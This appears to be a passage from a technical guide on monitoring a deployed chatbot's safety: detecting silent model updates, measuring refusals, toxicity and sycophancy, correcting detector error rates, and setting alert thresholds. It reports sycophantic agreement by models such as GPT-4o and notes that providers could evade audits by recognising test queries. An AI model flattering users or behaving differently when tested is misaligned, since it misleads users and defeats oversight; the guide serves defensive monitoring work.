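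Researchers have since found very cheap ways to detect that a model has changed. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or parts of words), and some APIs return some of these probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models. Over more than four months, they compared each day's average probabilities with the next day's and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, where users might expect more stability. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes; two did not reply and two said they could not share details. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter,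 a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the reply. It looks for prompts on which two possible first words are almost equally likely. Even with randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to the model can make one of them disappear. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. Sending five prompts ten times each also worked better than sending one prompt 50 times.

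Neither method can identify what changed. Both new server hardware and new safety training can shift the probabilities, and the model's response to "x" doesn't show how it handles harmful requests. A deployer could run the full probe set whenever such a check detects a change. The check would miss a change that affects only certain topics or a filter that "x" never sets off, so the daily probes are still necessary.

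A dishonest provider could also try to hide a change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that providers that secretly substitute another model might recognise test queries or mix replies from both models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore aims to use prompts that look like ordinary traffic. *You've Changed* (2025) compares larger samples of generated text from different dates and suggests that developers share the cost of collecting them.

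### Agreement where no refusal is due

Refusal labels cannot catch sycophancy, because the model should answer these users and disagree with them, and a reply that wrongly agrees is also labelled as a non-refusal. Suppose 40 of the example service's hourly requests contain a false belief or a risky plan that the model should challenge, and it normally challenges 30. If an update cuts that to 15, the service still refuses 40 requests an hour, but the share of these requests that it challenges falls from 75% to 37.5%. As with harmful requests, the operator has to find the messages that call for a challenge and then label whether each reply gives one.

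User ratings are an unreliable signal of excessive compliance, since the first users of GPT-4o's overly agreeable April 2025 update seemed to like it. If approval rises while the model challenges a smaller share of messages, that would be a reason to read some conversations.

Kirgis and colleagues used a fuller set of labels. For every turn, graders recorded pushback, praise, escalation, harmful advice and four other behaviours, each with a strength from 1 to 3. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists less sycophancy among the model's advances. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours, so an operator should pay more attention to changes in the same grader's scores than to how high the scores are.

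The labels should cover whole conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, includes 229 WildChat conversations whose first violation came after a clean opening. A detector that checked only first replies would have missed all of them. A single average per conversation would also hide differences in when good behaviour occurs. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often in the app, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation and GPT-5 did so more as it went on.

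Probe sets can test for sycophancy with pairs of prompts. For example, two prompts can attach the same lease. In one, the tenant is sure that the lease lets the landlord keep the deposit, and in the other, the tenant is sure that it doesn't. A model that agrees with both is basing its answer on the user's opinion rather than the lease. The operator can count these double agreements without needing a judge to decide how much praise is excessive.

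## How far can the automatic labels be trusted?

An operator with detectors for refusals, toxic replies and harmful requests gets an hourly count from each, and every count includes the detector's mistakes. These mistakes distort the count of a common event such as a refusal. Toxic replies are much rarer, so replies wrongly flagged as toxic can make up nearly all of their count.

### Why most toxicity flags are false

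*Sensitivity* is the share of toxic replies that a detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of non-toxic replies that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged replies that are toxic. Precision depends on how common toxic replies are, so a detector can have high precision on a benchmark where half the texts are toxic and very low precision in live traffic where few replies are toxic.

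Suppose the example service's detector catches 90% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The 1% is realistic, since OpenAI's free moderation model wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless replies in Waibl and colleagues' tests. The service sends 2,000 replies an hour, of which 0.2 are toxic on average, so the detector correctly flags 0.18 an hour. It also wrongly flags about 20 harmless replies an hour, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

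If a bad prompt makes toxic replies ten times as common, true flags rise to 1.8 an hour and the total rises from about 20.2 to 21.8. Nobody would notice, because an hourly count of 20 typically varies by about 4.5 (√20) through chance. Over a whole day, the burst adds 39 flags to the usual 484, but chance typically moves the daily total by 22, so an alert that rarely fires by mistake would probably miss that too.

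*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest makes a daily estimate of the share of viewed content that breaks its policies. If the true share is one in 1,000 and the labelling model wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, about half of its flags are false. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling prompts mainly to reduce false positives, as long as the model still catches an acceptable share of violations.

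A second, stricter check on the flagged replies can make the toxicity count more accurate. Suppose the example service sends these replies to a judging model that labels 90% of the toxic ones and only 1% of the harmless ones as toxic.

| | True flags per hour | False flags per hour | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector, normal hour | 0.18 | 20 | 20.2 | 0.9% |
| First detector, tenfold burst | 1.8 | 20 | 21.8 | 8% |
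| Both checks, normal hour | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 45% |
| Both checks, tenfold burst | 1.62 | 0.2 | 1.82 | 89% |

The burst now raises the number of confirmed flags fivefold, from about nine a day to 44. At the GPT-5.2 price that Waibl and colleagues reported, judging 484 flagged replies a day would cost about 46 cents, compared with $46 for judging every reply.

The second check might do worse than this, because the replies that the first detector wrongly flagged tend to be hard cases, such as quotations and speeches by fictional villains. If the judging model wrongly confirmed 10% of them, the burst would raise the count only from 2.2 an hour to 3.6. The operator should therefore measure the second check's errors on replies that the first detector flagged, not on ordinary ones. The second check also rejects a few toxic replies that the first detector flagged, so overall sensitivity falls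 to 81%.

### From the flag rate to the true rate

If an operator knows a detector's error rates, it can estimate the true rate from the flag rate. With a true rate t, sensitivity s and false positive rate f, the expected flag rate p is

p = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (p − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges and adds a confidence interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula.

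Suppose the example service's refusal detector finds 90% of refusals and wrongly flags 2% of other replies, close to GPT-4o's results in Quan and colleagues' sample. Each hour it flags 36 of the 40 refusals and about 39 of the 1,960 other replies. The flag rate is 3.76%, nearly twice the true refusal rate. The correction gives

(0.0376 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.02

which is the true rate of 2%, or 40 refusals an hour.

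The correction requires s to be greater than f, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes as doing better than random guessing. If s equals f, the flags provide no information and the formula divides by zero. If s is only slightly greater, small mistakes in the error rates cause large mistakes in the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting s − f, known as Youden's J, so readers can judge whether to trust a corrected figure.

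Even with a good detector, the estimate is unreliable when the event is very rare. The example service's true toxic rate is 0.01%. If the operator believes that f is 1% but it is really 1.1%, the corrected rate is 0.12%, twelve times the true rate. If f is really 0.9%, the corrected rate is below zero. To know f to within 0.01 percentage points, the operator would need human labels on nearly four million harmless replies.

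Impossible corrected rates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated a judging model's false positive rate on one film dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets an estimate to zero when the flag rate is lower than the false positive rate. Such a zero is weak evidence that the true rate is zero, because it shows only that flags are no more common than the detector's usual false positives.

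An alert can often use the raw flag rate, because a change in the true rate still shows up there if the labeler's error rates stay constant. If refusals rise from 40 to 60 an hour, the flags in this example rise from about 75 to 93. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate. Dobi and colleagues' rule of thumb is to correct the rate once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between machine and human labels approaches the smallest change that matters. By that rule, the example service should correct its refusal rate before quoting it.

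### Checking a sample by hand

Error rates come from comparing the detector's labels with human ones. The comparison should include unflagged replies, because checking only flagged ones would miss every false negative.

Suppose the example service's staff label 200 random flagged replies and 500 random unflagged replies each week. They should find about 96 refusals among the flagged replies (48%) and one among the unflagged (0.2%). Flagged replies are 3.76% of traffic, so the estimated refusal rate is

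3.76% × 0.48 + 96.24% × 0.002 ≈ 2.0%

If staff found three refusals among the unflagged replies instead of one, the estimate would rise to 2.4%. An audit of only the flagged replies would give 1.8% in both cases, so it would not show that the detector had begun to miss refusals.

More precise estimates need more human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false positive rate flags 30% of texts, and about 200 human labels give a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. That is far too wide for a refusal rate of 2%. Even with 1,000 labelled non-refusals, the example service's corrected rate could be between about 1% and 3%. Adding labelled refusals would hardly narrow this range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then choosing how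 many labels of each kind to add.

A random audit of 500 unflagged replies would include a missed toxic one only about once in 200 audits, so it can't measure the detector's sensitivity to toxic replies. The operator can instead run the detector on texts already known to be toxic. If it flags 90 out of 100, its sensitivity on texts of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. To capture more of the rare cases, Pinterest samples high-scoring content more heavily while giving every item some chance of selection. It then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection.

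An operator who skips human review can miss many defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a Singapore coffee brand's ordering assistant using generated test conversations. In one batch of 100, the automatic check failed none, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, mostly in ordering rather than safety. The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot help here, because a flag rate of zero always gives an estimate of zero or less.

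The judging model had flagged many of the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but these notes could not make a conversation fail. The program that decided between pass and fail checked only for crashes and missing replies and applied a few fixed rules. It did not use the judge's assessment. An operator can catch this kind of fault by sending a known bad reply through the whole system and checking that it appears on the chart.

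Human labels have errors too. When two people independently labelled 80 of these conversations, one found 15 with defects and the other found nine. Seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one person had missed. Seeing the detector's label can also sway auditors, so they should work without it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges this weakness in its own labelling form.

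An unchanged detector still needs a new audit when the language model changes. Fiedler had the same judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Using one set of error rates to correct both models' results ranked the better model as worse, with high confidence. Prediction-powered estimates, which combine machine labels with human labels from each model, were more stable in Fiedler's simulations.

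### How a detector ages

A detector can get worse without any change to its code. Users invent coded insults that were not in its training data, and new models phrase refusals differently. For example, apologies almost disappeared from refusals between early 2024 and early 2026. The detector's error rates can also change when the mix of traffic changes.

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested five monitors for a toxicity classifier that faces new kinds of text. Each monitor compares the new texts with a reference set and fires when the difference exceeds a threshold. In one experiment, they trained the classifier on Civil Comments data from before 2017 and tested it on comments from 2017. In the other, they trained it on a different set of comments and tested it on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be difficult.

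| Monitor | What it measures | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global text drift | Distance between character patterns | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Identity harm | Rise in the share of attacks on an identity | 0.005 | **0.033** | No labels |
| Uncertainty | Rise in average uncertainty | 0.03 | 0.007 | **0.219** |
| Toxic risk | Rise in average toxicity score | 0.03 | −0.001 | **0.141** |
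| False-negative risk | Rise in missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | 0.005 | **0.012** | **0.131** |

On Civil Comments, the share of comments that the classifier called toxic fell by 0.1 percentage points while missed toxic comments rose by 1.2 points, so an alert on the toxic flag rate would not have fired.

Xin and colleagues conclude that monitors focused on harm catch changes that monitoring global drift misses. But the two that fired on Civil Comments relied on labels for identity attacks and true toxicity. None of the three that could have run on unlabelled traffic fired. A live service would have to get labels from delayed human reviews or use a rough substitute, such as disagreement between detectors. The false-negative monitor can also fire because more comments are toxic, even if the classifier still catches the same share. Both experiments used stored datasets,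 in which toxic comments were far more common than in most chatbot traffic.

When a monitor fired, Xin and colleagues retrained the classifier on 800 recent examples, chosen mainly because the classifier was likely to get them wrong. Sensitivity rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. They also report that 800 randomly chosen examples gave lower sensitivity than the selected ones but fewer missed toxic comments. On the same test set, lower sensitivity would mean more missed toxic comments, not fewer, so it is unclear how much the selection helped.

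### Watching the scores

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares whole distributions of scores rather than averages, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. It holds a fixed reference set of scores and a sliding window of the latest ones. For every possible score x, it computes the share of each set at or below x, and then takes the largest gap:

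D = max |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 70% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.25. Leong set the alarm threshold by running the monitor on 50 streams in which nothing changed and choosing a value near the top of the range that occurred by chance.

Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests. Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers. A test succeeded if the alarm fired after the change and did not fire on a matching unchanged stream, and 86.8% of tests succeeded. Every changed stream triggered an alarm, so the failures were all due to premature or false alarms. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts, or just over a minute of the example service's traffic.

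This speed reflects an extreme change, in which traffic switched at once from harmless to mostly harmful prompts. In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, the KS monitor caught at least 80% of the changes only when the new prompts reached about 20% of traffic. If attackers doubled the example service's harmful requests, those requests would rise only from 1% to 2% of traffic.

The KS monitor also raises more false alarms when harmless traffic is varied. Its false alarm rate was 4.3% on uniform traffic but 23.4% on a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. Setting the threshold on representative traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. Leong ran this test with only one classifier.

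Most importantly, Leong measured shifts in scores, not loss of accuracy. Scores can rise because users send more abuse, which the detector may still label correctly. A detector can also become less accurate without any shift in scores, if it gives new insults the same low scores as harmless text. A KS alarm is a good reason to audit the detector, but not proof that the detector has become less accurate.

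### When a detector stops without an error

Leong also found that judging models can fail to produce labels if the operator sets their token limit too low. Reasoning models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and this counts toward the limit. Leong asked o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the safety risk of 100 prompts with a single number. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of the three returned a valid score for any prompt. With 500 tokens, each returned valid scores for at least 99 prompts and separated the harmful ones from the harmless ones perfectly.

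With the low token limit, the models used all their tokens on reasoning and returned an empty string with no error message. Leong's program initially treated an empty reply as unsafe, which produced false positives. A program that treats it as safe would instead record no toxic output, even if there was a lot.

A token limit that works in testing can still fail on the requests that matter most. On simple harmless prompts, o3 gave valid scores half the time at 46 tokens, but it needed 117 tokens to match that rate on harmful prompts with extra text attached. The harmful prompts were also longer, which may explain some of the difference. Empty replies and a judge's refusals to label both leave labels missing, and the operator can set an alert on their share.

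The one use of false positives here is to show that the detector is still running. The example service's first toxicity detector normally raises about 20 flags an hour, so an hour without any almost certainly means a fault. A zero count after the second check does not reliably reveal a fault, because it occurs in about 70% of normal hours. Sending a known toxic text through both checks every hour, and excluding it from the live count, would test the second check as well.

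### Has the detector changed, or the model?

A jump in flags may come from the language model, its users or the detector. To test the detector, an operator can keep a fixed set of human-labelled replies and rescore them regularly. These replies stay the same even if the live model or its users change, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the detector.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested this idea with two monitors, one on live scores and one on the frozen items. If the frozen-item monitor fires before the live one or soon after it, the method attributes the change to the judge. Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 frozen items and one rescored for every five live items, the method detected the swap in all 60 runs on assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the service under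 test.

The method did much worse with a smaller set of 50 frozen items, one rescored for every 20 live items. It detected the same swap in only four of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li made the judge artificially harsher, the method with this smaller set wrongly attributed the change to the service in 48 of 60 runs on assistant replies, because the live monitor fired long before the frozen-item one.

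In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) replaced judging models with newer versions and found that comparing average scores is not enough to check a new version. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of research proposals the same score but still wrote a different, specific explanation for each, so reading only the explanations would not have revealed the problem.

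Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating if the scores have all moved but kept their order, and scoring the old items again with the new judge if the order has changed. They advise against using a new judge that gives most items the same score. About 200 calls on a frozen set were enough to tell these cases apart. The set should resemble the service's own replies, because a judge's performance can depend on the task. Mistral Small 3.2 could still tell good from bad when it reviewed code.

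The cause of a change in the flag rate is easier to find if the operator stores the detector's name, version, instructions, threshold and token limit with each label. If the provider does not announce updates, the operator can rescore last week's replies. If the flag rate for those replies is now different, the detector has probably changed.

A second detector, preferably from another company, helps to interpret a jump in live traffic:

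| Frozen items | Main detector's live flags | Second detector's live flags | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores change | Up | Steady | The main detector changed |
| Steady | Up | Up | The model or its users changed |
| Steady | Up | Steady | The main detector misreads a new kind of harmless text |
| Steady | Steady | Up | The main detector misses a new kind of abuse, or the second one changed |

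These are only likely causes, since two detectors can share a blind spot, as the two judging models did in Telugu. Frozen items contain no new slang, so a detector can keep scoring them correctly while it misses more and more live abuse. The operator so needs fresh items alongside the permanent ones, as with probe sets.

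## Where should the threshold be set?

An operator with reliable labels still has to choose a threshold for the alert. If the example service alerted at 45 refusals an hour, chance alone would trigger five or six alerts a day. If it alerted at 90, it would miss the filter fault that raises refusals to 58. The operator can base the threshold on what it will tolerate, how the count normally varies, or how much harm false alarms and missed faults do.

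### Fixed limits and moving baselines

A fixed limit is a level that the operator will not accept, whatever the cause. An example from Microsoft sets a safety target of under 1% unsafe replies and shows a service on track at 0.6%. Such a limit is easy to explain, but a small sample can exceed it by chance. Microsoft (2025) suggests evaluating, for example, 10 live replies an hour, or 240 a day. With samples of that size, a service with a constant true rate of 0.6% would still measure above 1% on about one day in six.

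Fixed limits also don't account for what is normal for a given model. In Kireyev's data, one GPT-4 release refused 11% of the riskiest requests and another refused 42%. An alert set at 30% would not have fired for the first release but would have fired constantly for the second.

A relative limit is based on the service's own history. Pan, in *The AI Ops Dashboard Nobody Builds Until It's Too Late*, recommends an alert when the refusal rate rises more than two standard deviations above its rolling 30-day baseline. Pan worries about a rate that creeps from 2% to 8% over three months, but a rolling baseline is bad at detecting gradual rises. If the daily rate climbs steadily, the alert will fire in the first few days, while the baseline is still flat. The climb then inflates the standard deviation. Each day's rate is only about 1.8 standard deviations above the average of the previous 30 days,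 however steep the climb, so the alert mostly stops firing. After a sudden jump that nobody repairs, the alert stops after about six days.

With a short baseline, a lasting fault starts to count as normal even sooner. AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection* gives an example for a count of advertising requests, where the limit is the median of the last 60 minutes plus three standard deviations. If the count jumped and stayed up, this limit would rise above the new level within about eight minutes.

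CloudWatch's built-in anomaly detection trains on up to two weeks of data and accounts for hourly, daily and weekly patterns, such as more refusals on weekday evenings. It can also monitor a calculated ratio, such as guardrail interventions per request. However, it keeps retraining, so the effects of an unrepaired fault can become part of its normal range. AWS lets customers exclude deployments and other unusual periods from the training data, and operators should also exclude known incidents.

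Using a fixed limit and a relative limit together covers some of these gaps. When Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 model endpoints, they reported a change only if their hourly test value was above a fixed floor and also at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The floor filtered out tiny shifts on very stable endpoints, and the relative limit prevented false alarms on erratic ones. They had no record of true changes to use in tuning these numbers. For refusals, an operator could use a baseline from a month that staff have reviewed and add a fixed ceiling.

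### A control limit for refusals

Factories have used a standard formula for relative limits since the 1920s. Suppose each reply has the same independent chance p of being a refusal. The number of refusals in n replies then has a variance of np(1 − p), and dividing by n gives the standard deviation of the refusal rate:

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The control limit is the baseline plus a chosen number of standard deviations, usually three:

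limit = p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

For the example service, p is 0.02 and n is 2,000, so the limit is 0.02 + 3 × 0.00313, or 2.94%. That is 58.8 refusals, so the alert fires at 59.

*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), which applies this method to groups of AI agents, gives the usual false alarm rate for three standard deviations as 0.27%, counting both unusually high and low values. Counting only high values halves the rate to 0.135%, which would mean one false alarm about every 740 hours, or roughly one a month.

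This figure is calculated from a normal distribution, which is symmetrical. Refusal counts have a longer tail on the high side, because they can't fall below zero but can rise a long way. The exact binomial probability of 59 or more refusals is 0.26%, or one hour in 380. Staff would therefore get a false alarm about every 16 days, nearly twice the rate the formula gives.

The operator can avoid this error by choosing a false alarm rate first and then finding the count that produces it. *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*, part of a manual for the statistics program SAS, describes these "probability limits" as an alternative to limits set at a multiple of the standard deviation. For the example service, 60 or more refusals occur by chance about once every 590 hours, and 61 or more about once every 935 hours. The threshold of more than 60 used in earlier examples is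 therefore the lowest that keeps false alarms rarer than one in 740 hours.

These calculations also assume that refusals vary only by chance. *Beta regression control chart for monitoring fractions and proportions* (2018) warns that a wrong estimate of the spread can cause many false alarms or hide real changes. If a few talkative users or one news story can cause many refusals at once, the hourly standard deviation might be 9 instead of 6.3. A limit of 59 would then give a false alarm about every two days. The operator should measure the spread in past hours and use that figure if it is larger than the one expected from chance.

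The limit also has to suit the count the software produces. The refusal detector described earlier flags about 75 replies an hour, including 39 that are not refusals. Its control limit is 101 flags, which it would reach only if true refusals rose to about 69. The false flags therefore make the alert less sensitive, even though their hourly average stays the same.

### The two-standard-deviation rule

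Many tools and guides suggest two standard deviations instead of three. AWS's *class AnomalyDetectionAlarm (construct)* uses two as its default and describes values above five or six as rare in practice. For the example service, Pan's rule with an hourly count would fire at 53 refusals. The normal approximation gives one false alarm every 44 hours, and the exact binomial calculation gives one every 37. AWS's default also triggers on unusually low values, for a total of about one false alarm every 22 hours.

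People will soon ignore an alert that gives a false alarm every day or two. A threshold of two standard deviations may still be reasonable for a line on a chart that somebody checks each morning, or for a daily rate, where it gives about one false alarm every six weeks.

Requiring repeated breaches makes the lower limit more usable. AWS offers "M out of N" alarms, which fire when, for example, two of the last three hours exceed the limit. With a limit of 53 refusals, this would cut false alarms to about one in 700 hours, though the alert could not fire before the second hour of a fault. Requiring consecutive breaches is riskier. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running reliable services, describes a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten, so an alert that requires ten bad minutes in a row never fires.

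An operator can also add rules for other patterns, such as a long run of hours above average. Minitab's *Assistant Binomial and Poisson Capability* points out that each added test raises the false alarm rate, so the individual limits may have to go up. For slow changes, a cumulative sum, which adds up small excesses from hour to hour, is usually better than a low hourly limit.

### Quiet hours and minimum volumes

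The control limit depends on how many replies the window contains, so a service that is busy by day and quiet at night can't use one percentage for both. The formula allows for this, but its false alarm rate gets worse as the window gets smaller:

| Replies in the window | Expected refusals | Limit | Alert fires at | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 4.97% | 10 refusals | 1 in 134 |
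| 2,000 | 40 | 2.94% | 59 refusals | 1 in 380 |
| 48,000 | 960 | 2.19% | 1,053 refusals | 1 in 680 |

According to Levinson's *Are Your Attribute Control Charts Obsolete?* (2012), the normal approximation works best when a window contains an expected four to six events or more. At a 2% refusal rate, that means at least 200 to 300 replies. The table suggests that this is too few for an alert, because the approximation is worst in the far tail, where the alert limit is. With 200 replies, the operator would have to wait for 12 refusals before alerting to keep false alarms below one in 740 windows.

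Percentages become useless when traffic is very low. Google gives the example of a system with ten requests an hour, where one failure produces a 10% error rate. An alert rule should therefore include a minimum volume, and the software can widen the window until it contains enough replies. Google also suggests combining related services or sending artificial requests to supplement real traffic. However, a combined figure can hide the complete failure of one small service, and successful artificial requests can hide failures that only real users encounter. A deployer with a small Swahili service could combine its refusal counts with those of its Zulu service, but it should still check each service separately over a longer period.

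### Lower limits for over-compliance

An alert on falling refusals needs a lower limit. The control formula gives 40 − 18.8, or 21.2, so the example service should alert at 21 refusals or fewer. The distribution has a shorter tail on the low side, so this limit causes a false alarm only about once in 1,500 hours. That is a quarter as often as the upper limit, which is also set at three standard deviations, but it makes the lower alert less sensitive than it could be. Alerting at 22 or fewer would cause a false alarm about once in 780 hours.

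Neither limit is very useful. Even a complete failure of the safeguards leaves an average of 22 mistaken refusals an hour, so a limit of 21 would catch it in only 47% of hours and a limit of 22 in 56%. A model that wrongly refused slightly more allowed requests could lose every safeguard and rarely trigger the alert.

A limit on the share of harmful requests answered works much better. With perfect labels, an alert set at eight or more answers to the 20 harmful requests in an hour would fire by chance about once in 2,400 hours. If the model began answering half of such requests, the alert would fire in 87% of hours.

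The same method gives a lower limit for probes. For 200 harmful prompts with a normal refusal rate of 95%, three standard deviations below the average is 180.8 refusals, so the alert fires at 180 or fewer. A daily run would produce about one false alarm a year. When a run falls just below the limit, the operator can repeat it before calling anyone, which is impossible with live traffic.

### Rare toxic replies

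The control formula produces too many false alarms for toxic output. With an average of 0.2 toxic replies an hour, the standard deviation is √0.2, or 0.45, and three standard deviations above the average is 1.5. The alert would therefore fire at two or more toxic replies in an hour, which happens by chance once in 57 hours rather than the expected once in 740.

For rare, independent events, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k events when the average is λ:

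P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

ASTM's *A Primer on the Poisson Distribution and Applications in Quality Control*, from an organisation that publishes industrial standards, shows how to build a chart from the average alone, because the standard deviation is its square root. In its example, an average of four blemishes gives a limit of ten. For counts below one, it is safer to add up the probabilities directly:

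| Toxic replies in an hour | By chance, at 0.2 an hour | During a tenfold burst, at 2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 hour in 5.5 | 86% of hours |
| 2 or more | 1 hour in 57 | 59% of hours |
| 3 or more | 1 hour in 870 | 32% of hours |
| 4 or more | 1 hour in 17,600 | 14% of hours |

A threshold of three is the natural choice for the example service. It gives a false alarm about every five weeks. During a tenfold burst, it has about a one-in-three chance of triggering an alert each hour, so staff would typically hear of the burst after about three hours.

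These figures hold only if a person has confirmed each toxic reply. With only the two automatic checks described earlier, which give about 0.36 flags in a normal hour, three or more in an hour would occur by chance about once a week. Raising the limit to four would cut this to once in 1,900 hours, but the alert would then fire in only 11% of the hours in a tenfold burst. Having a person check the roughly nine replies a day that both detectors flag takes little time and allows the limit to stay at three.

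Some outputs are serious enough for an alert on a single confirmed case:

- sexual material that depicts a child
- usable instructions for a weapon that could kill many people
- encouragement to a user who has said that they are considering suicide
- a credible threat against a named person
- open hatred on a public account, where one post can reach millions

In these cases the harm may be irreversible, or a single failure is strong evidence that a safeguard is broken. A villain's lines in a novel or a translated insult do not belong on the list. A private insult to one user usually doesn't either, although the service should still apologise and count it.

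An alert on a single case needs an extremely accurate detector. Suppose one such reply occurs each month and the detector wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless replies. A reviewer at the example service would then see about 14 false flags for each real one, which is tolerable. Google adds that when one failure matters this much, the alert arrives too late to prevent it. The output filter has to prevent the harm, and the alert can only help staff stop the next case.

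### Pairing a long window with a short one

A one-hour window still counts refusals caused by a fault after engineers have repaired it. In the earlier example, a filter fault at 14:10 pushes refusals from 40 to 100 an hour. If engineers repair it at 15:00, the count for the previous 60 minutes stays at or above 59 until about 15:41. Until then, staff can't tell from the alert whether the repair worked.

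Google's solution is to alert only when both a long and a short window exceed their limits. Suppose the example service also requires at least five refusals in the last five minutes, where it normally expects three or four. During the fault it would expect about eight, and the count would reach five in 92% of checks. After the repair, the count would usually fall below five within five minutes, ending the alert. The long window prevents a brief burst of refusals from triggering an alert.

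Google uses these pairs to track an *error budget*. A service level objective (SLO) states what share of events must go well over a period, and the budget is the number of failures that this leaves room for. The *burn rate* measures how quickly the service is using it up:

burn rate = observed share of failures / allowed share of failures

At a burn rate of 1, the service uses its whole budget in exactly the period allowed. Google recommends paging someone immediately if the budget is burning fast, and filing a ticket that can wait until the next working day if it is burning slowly. The last two columns below apply Google's starting values to the example service, with invented objectives of at most 4% refusals and at most one toxic reply in 5,000 over 30 days.

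| Long and short windows | Burn rate | Budget used | Response | Refusal rate needed | Toxic replies needed in the long window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | Page | 57.6% | 6 |
| 6 hours, 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | Page | 24% | 15 |
| 24 hours, 2 hours | 3 | 10% | Ticket | 12% | 29 |
| 3 days, 6 hours | 1 | 10% | Ticket | 4% | 29 |

These multiples do not suit refusals. If a broken filter made the service refuse half of all requests, the one-hour alert would not fire, and the six-hour alert would need nearly three hours to fire. Google chose the multiples for an objective of 99.9%, where failures are rare. It warns that with an objective of 90%, the one-hour page could never fire, because even a complete outage uses only 1.4% of the monthly budget in an hour. An operator can use the paired windows for refusals but should set the thresholds with a control limit.

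Burn rates suit toxic output better, provided the windows are long. A burst of two toxic replies an hour would set off the three-day ticket after about eight hours. That is slower than an alert on three in an hour, but the ticket would also catch a rate of 0.5 an hour, which the hourly alert would usually miss for days. Google Cloud's *Alerting on budget burn rate* similarly recommends detecting slow burns with a long window and a threshold only modestly above the ideal rate. The five-minute window is of little use here because even at six toxic replies an hour, about 60% of five-minute periods contain none, so the alert would keep switching on and off.

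Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* uses the same ratio of short to long windows and the same thresholds for the two paging alerts, so an operator may find these values already filled in. They are a starting point for website errors and were not chosen for refusals.

### Alarms within one conversation

An operator can also set a threshold for a single conversation, so that software stops a harmful exchange before it ends. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues tested a simple version in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026). After each step, another model estimates the probability that the text so far is safe. The alarm sounds the first time this estimate drops below a threshold λ.

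To choose λ, they used *conformal risk control*, which sets a threshold from labelled examples. For n safe conversations and a permitted false alarm rate ε, it takes the highest λ that satisfies

(n/(n + 1)) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

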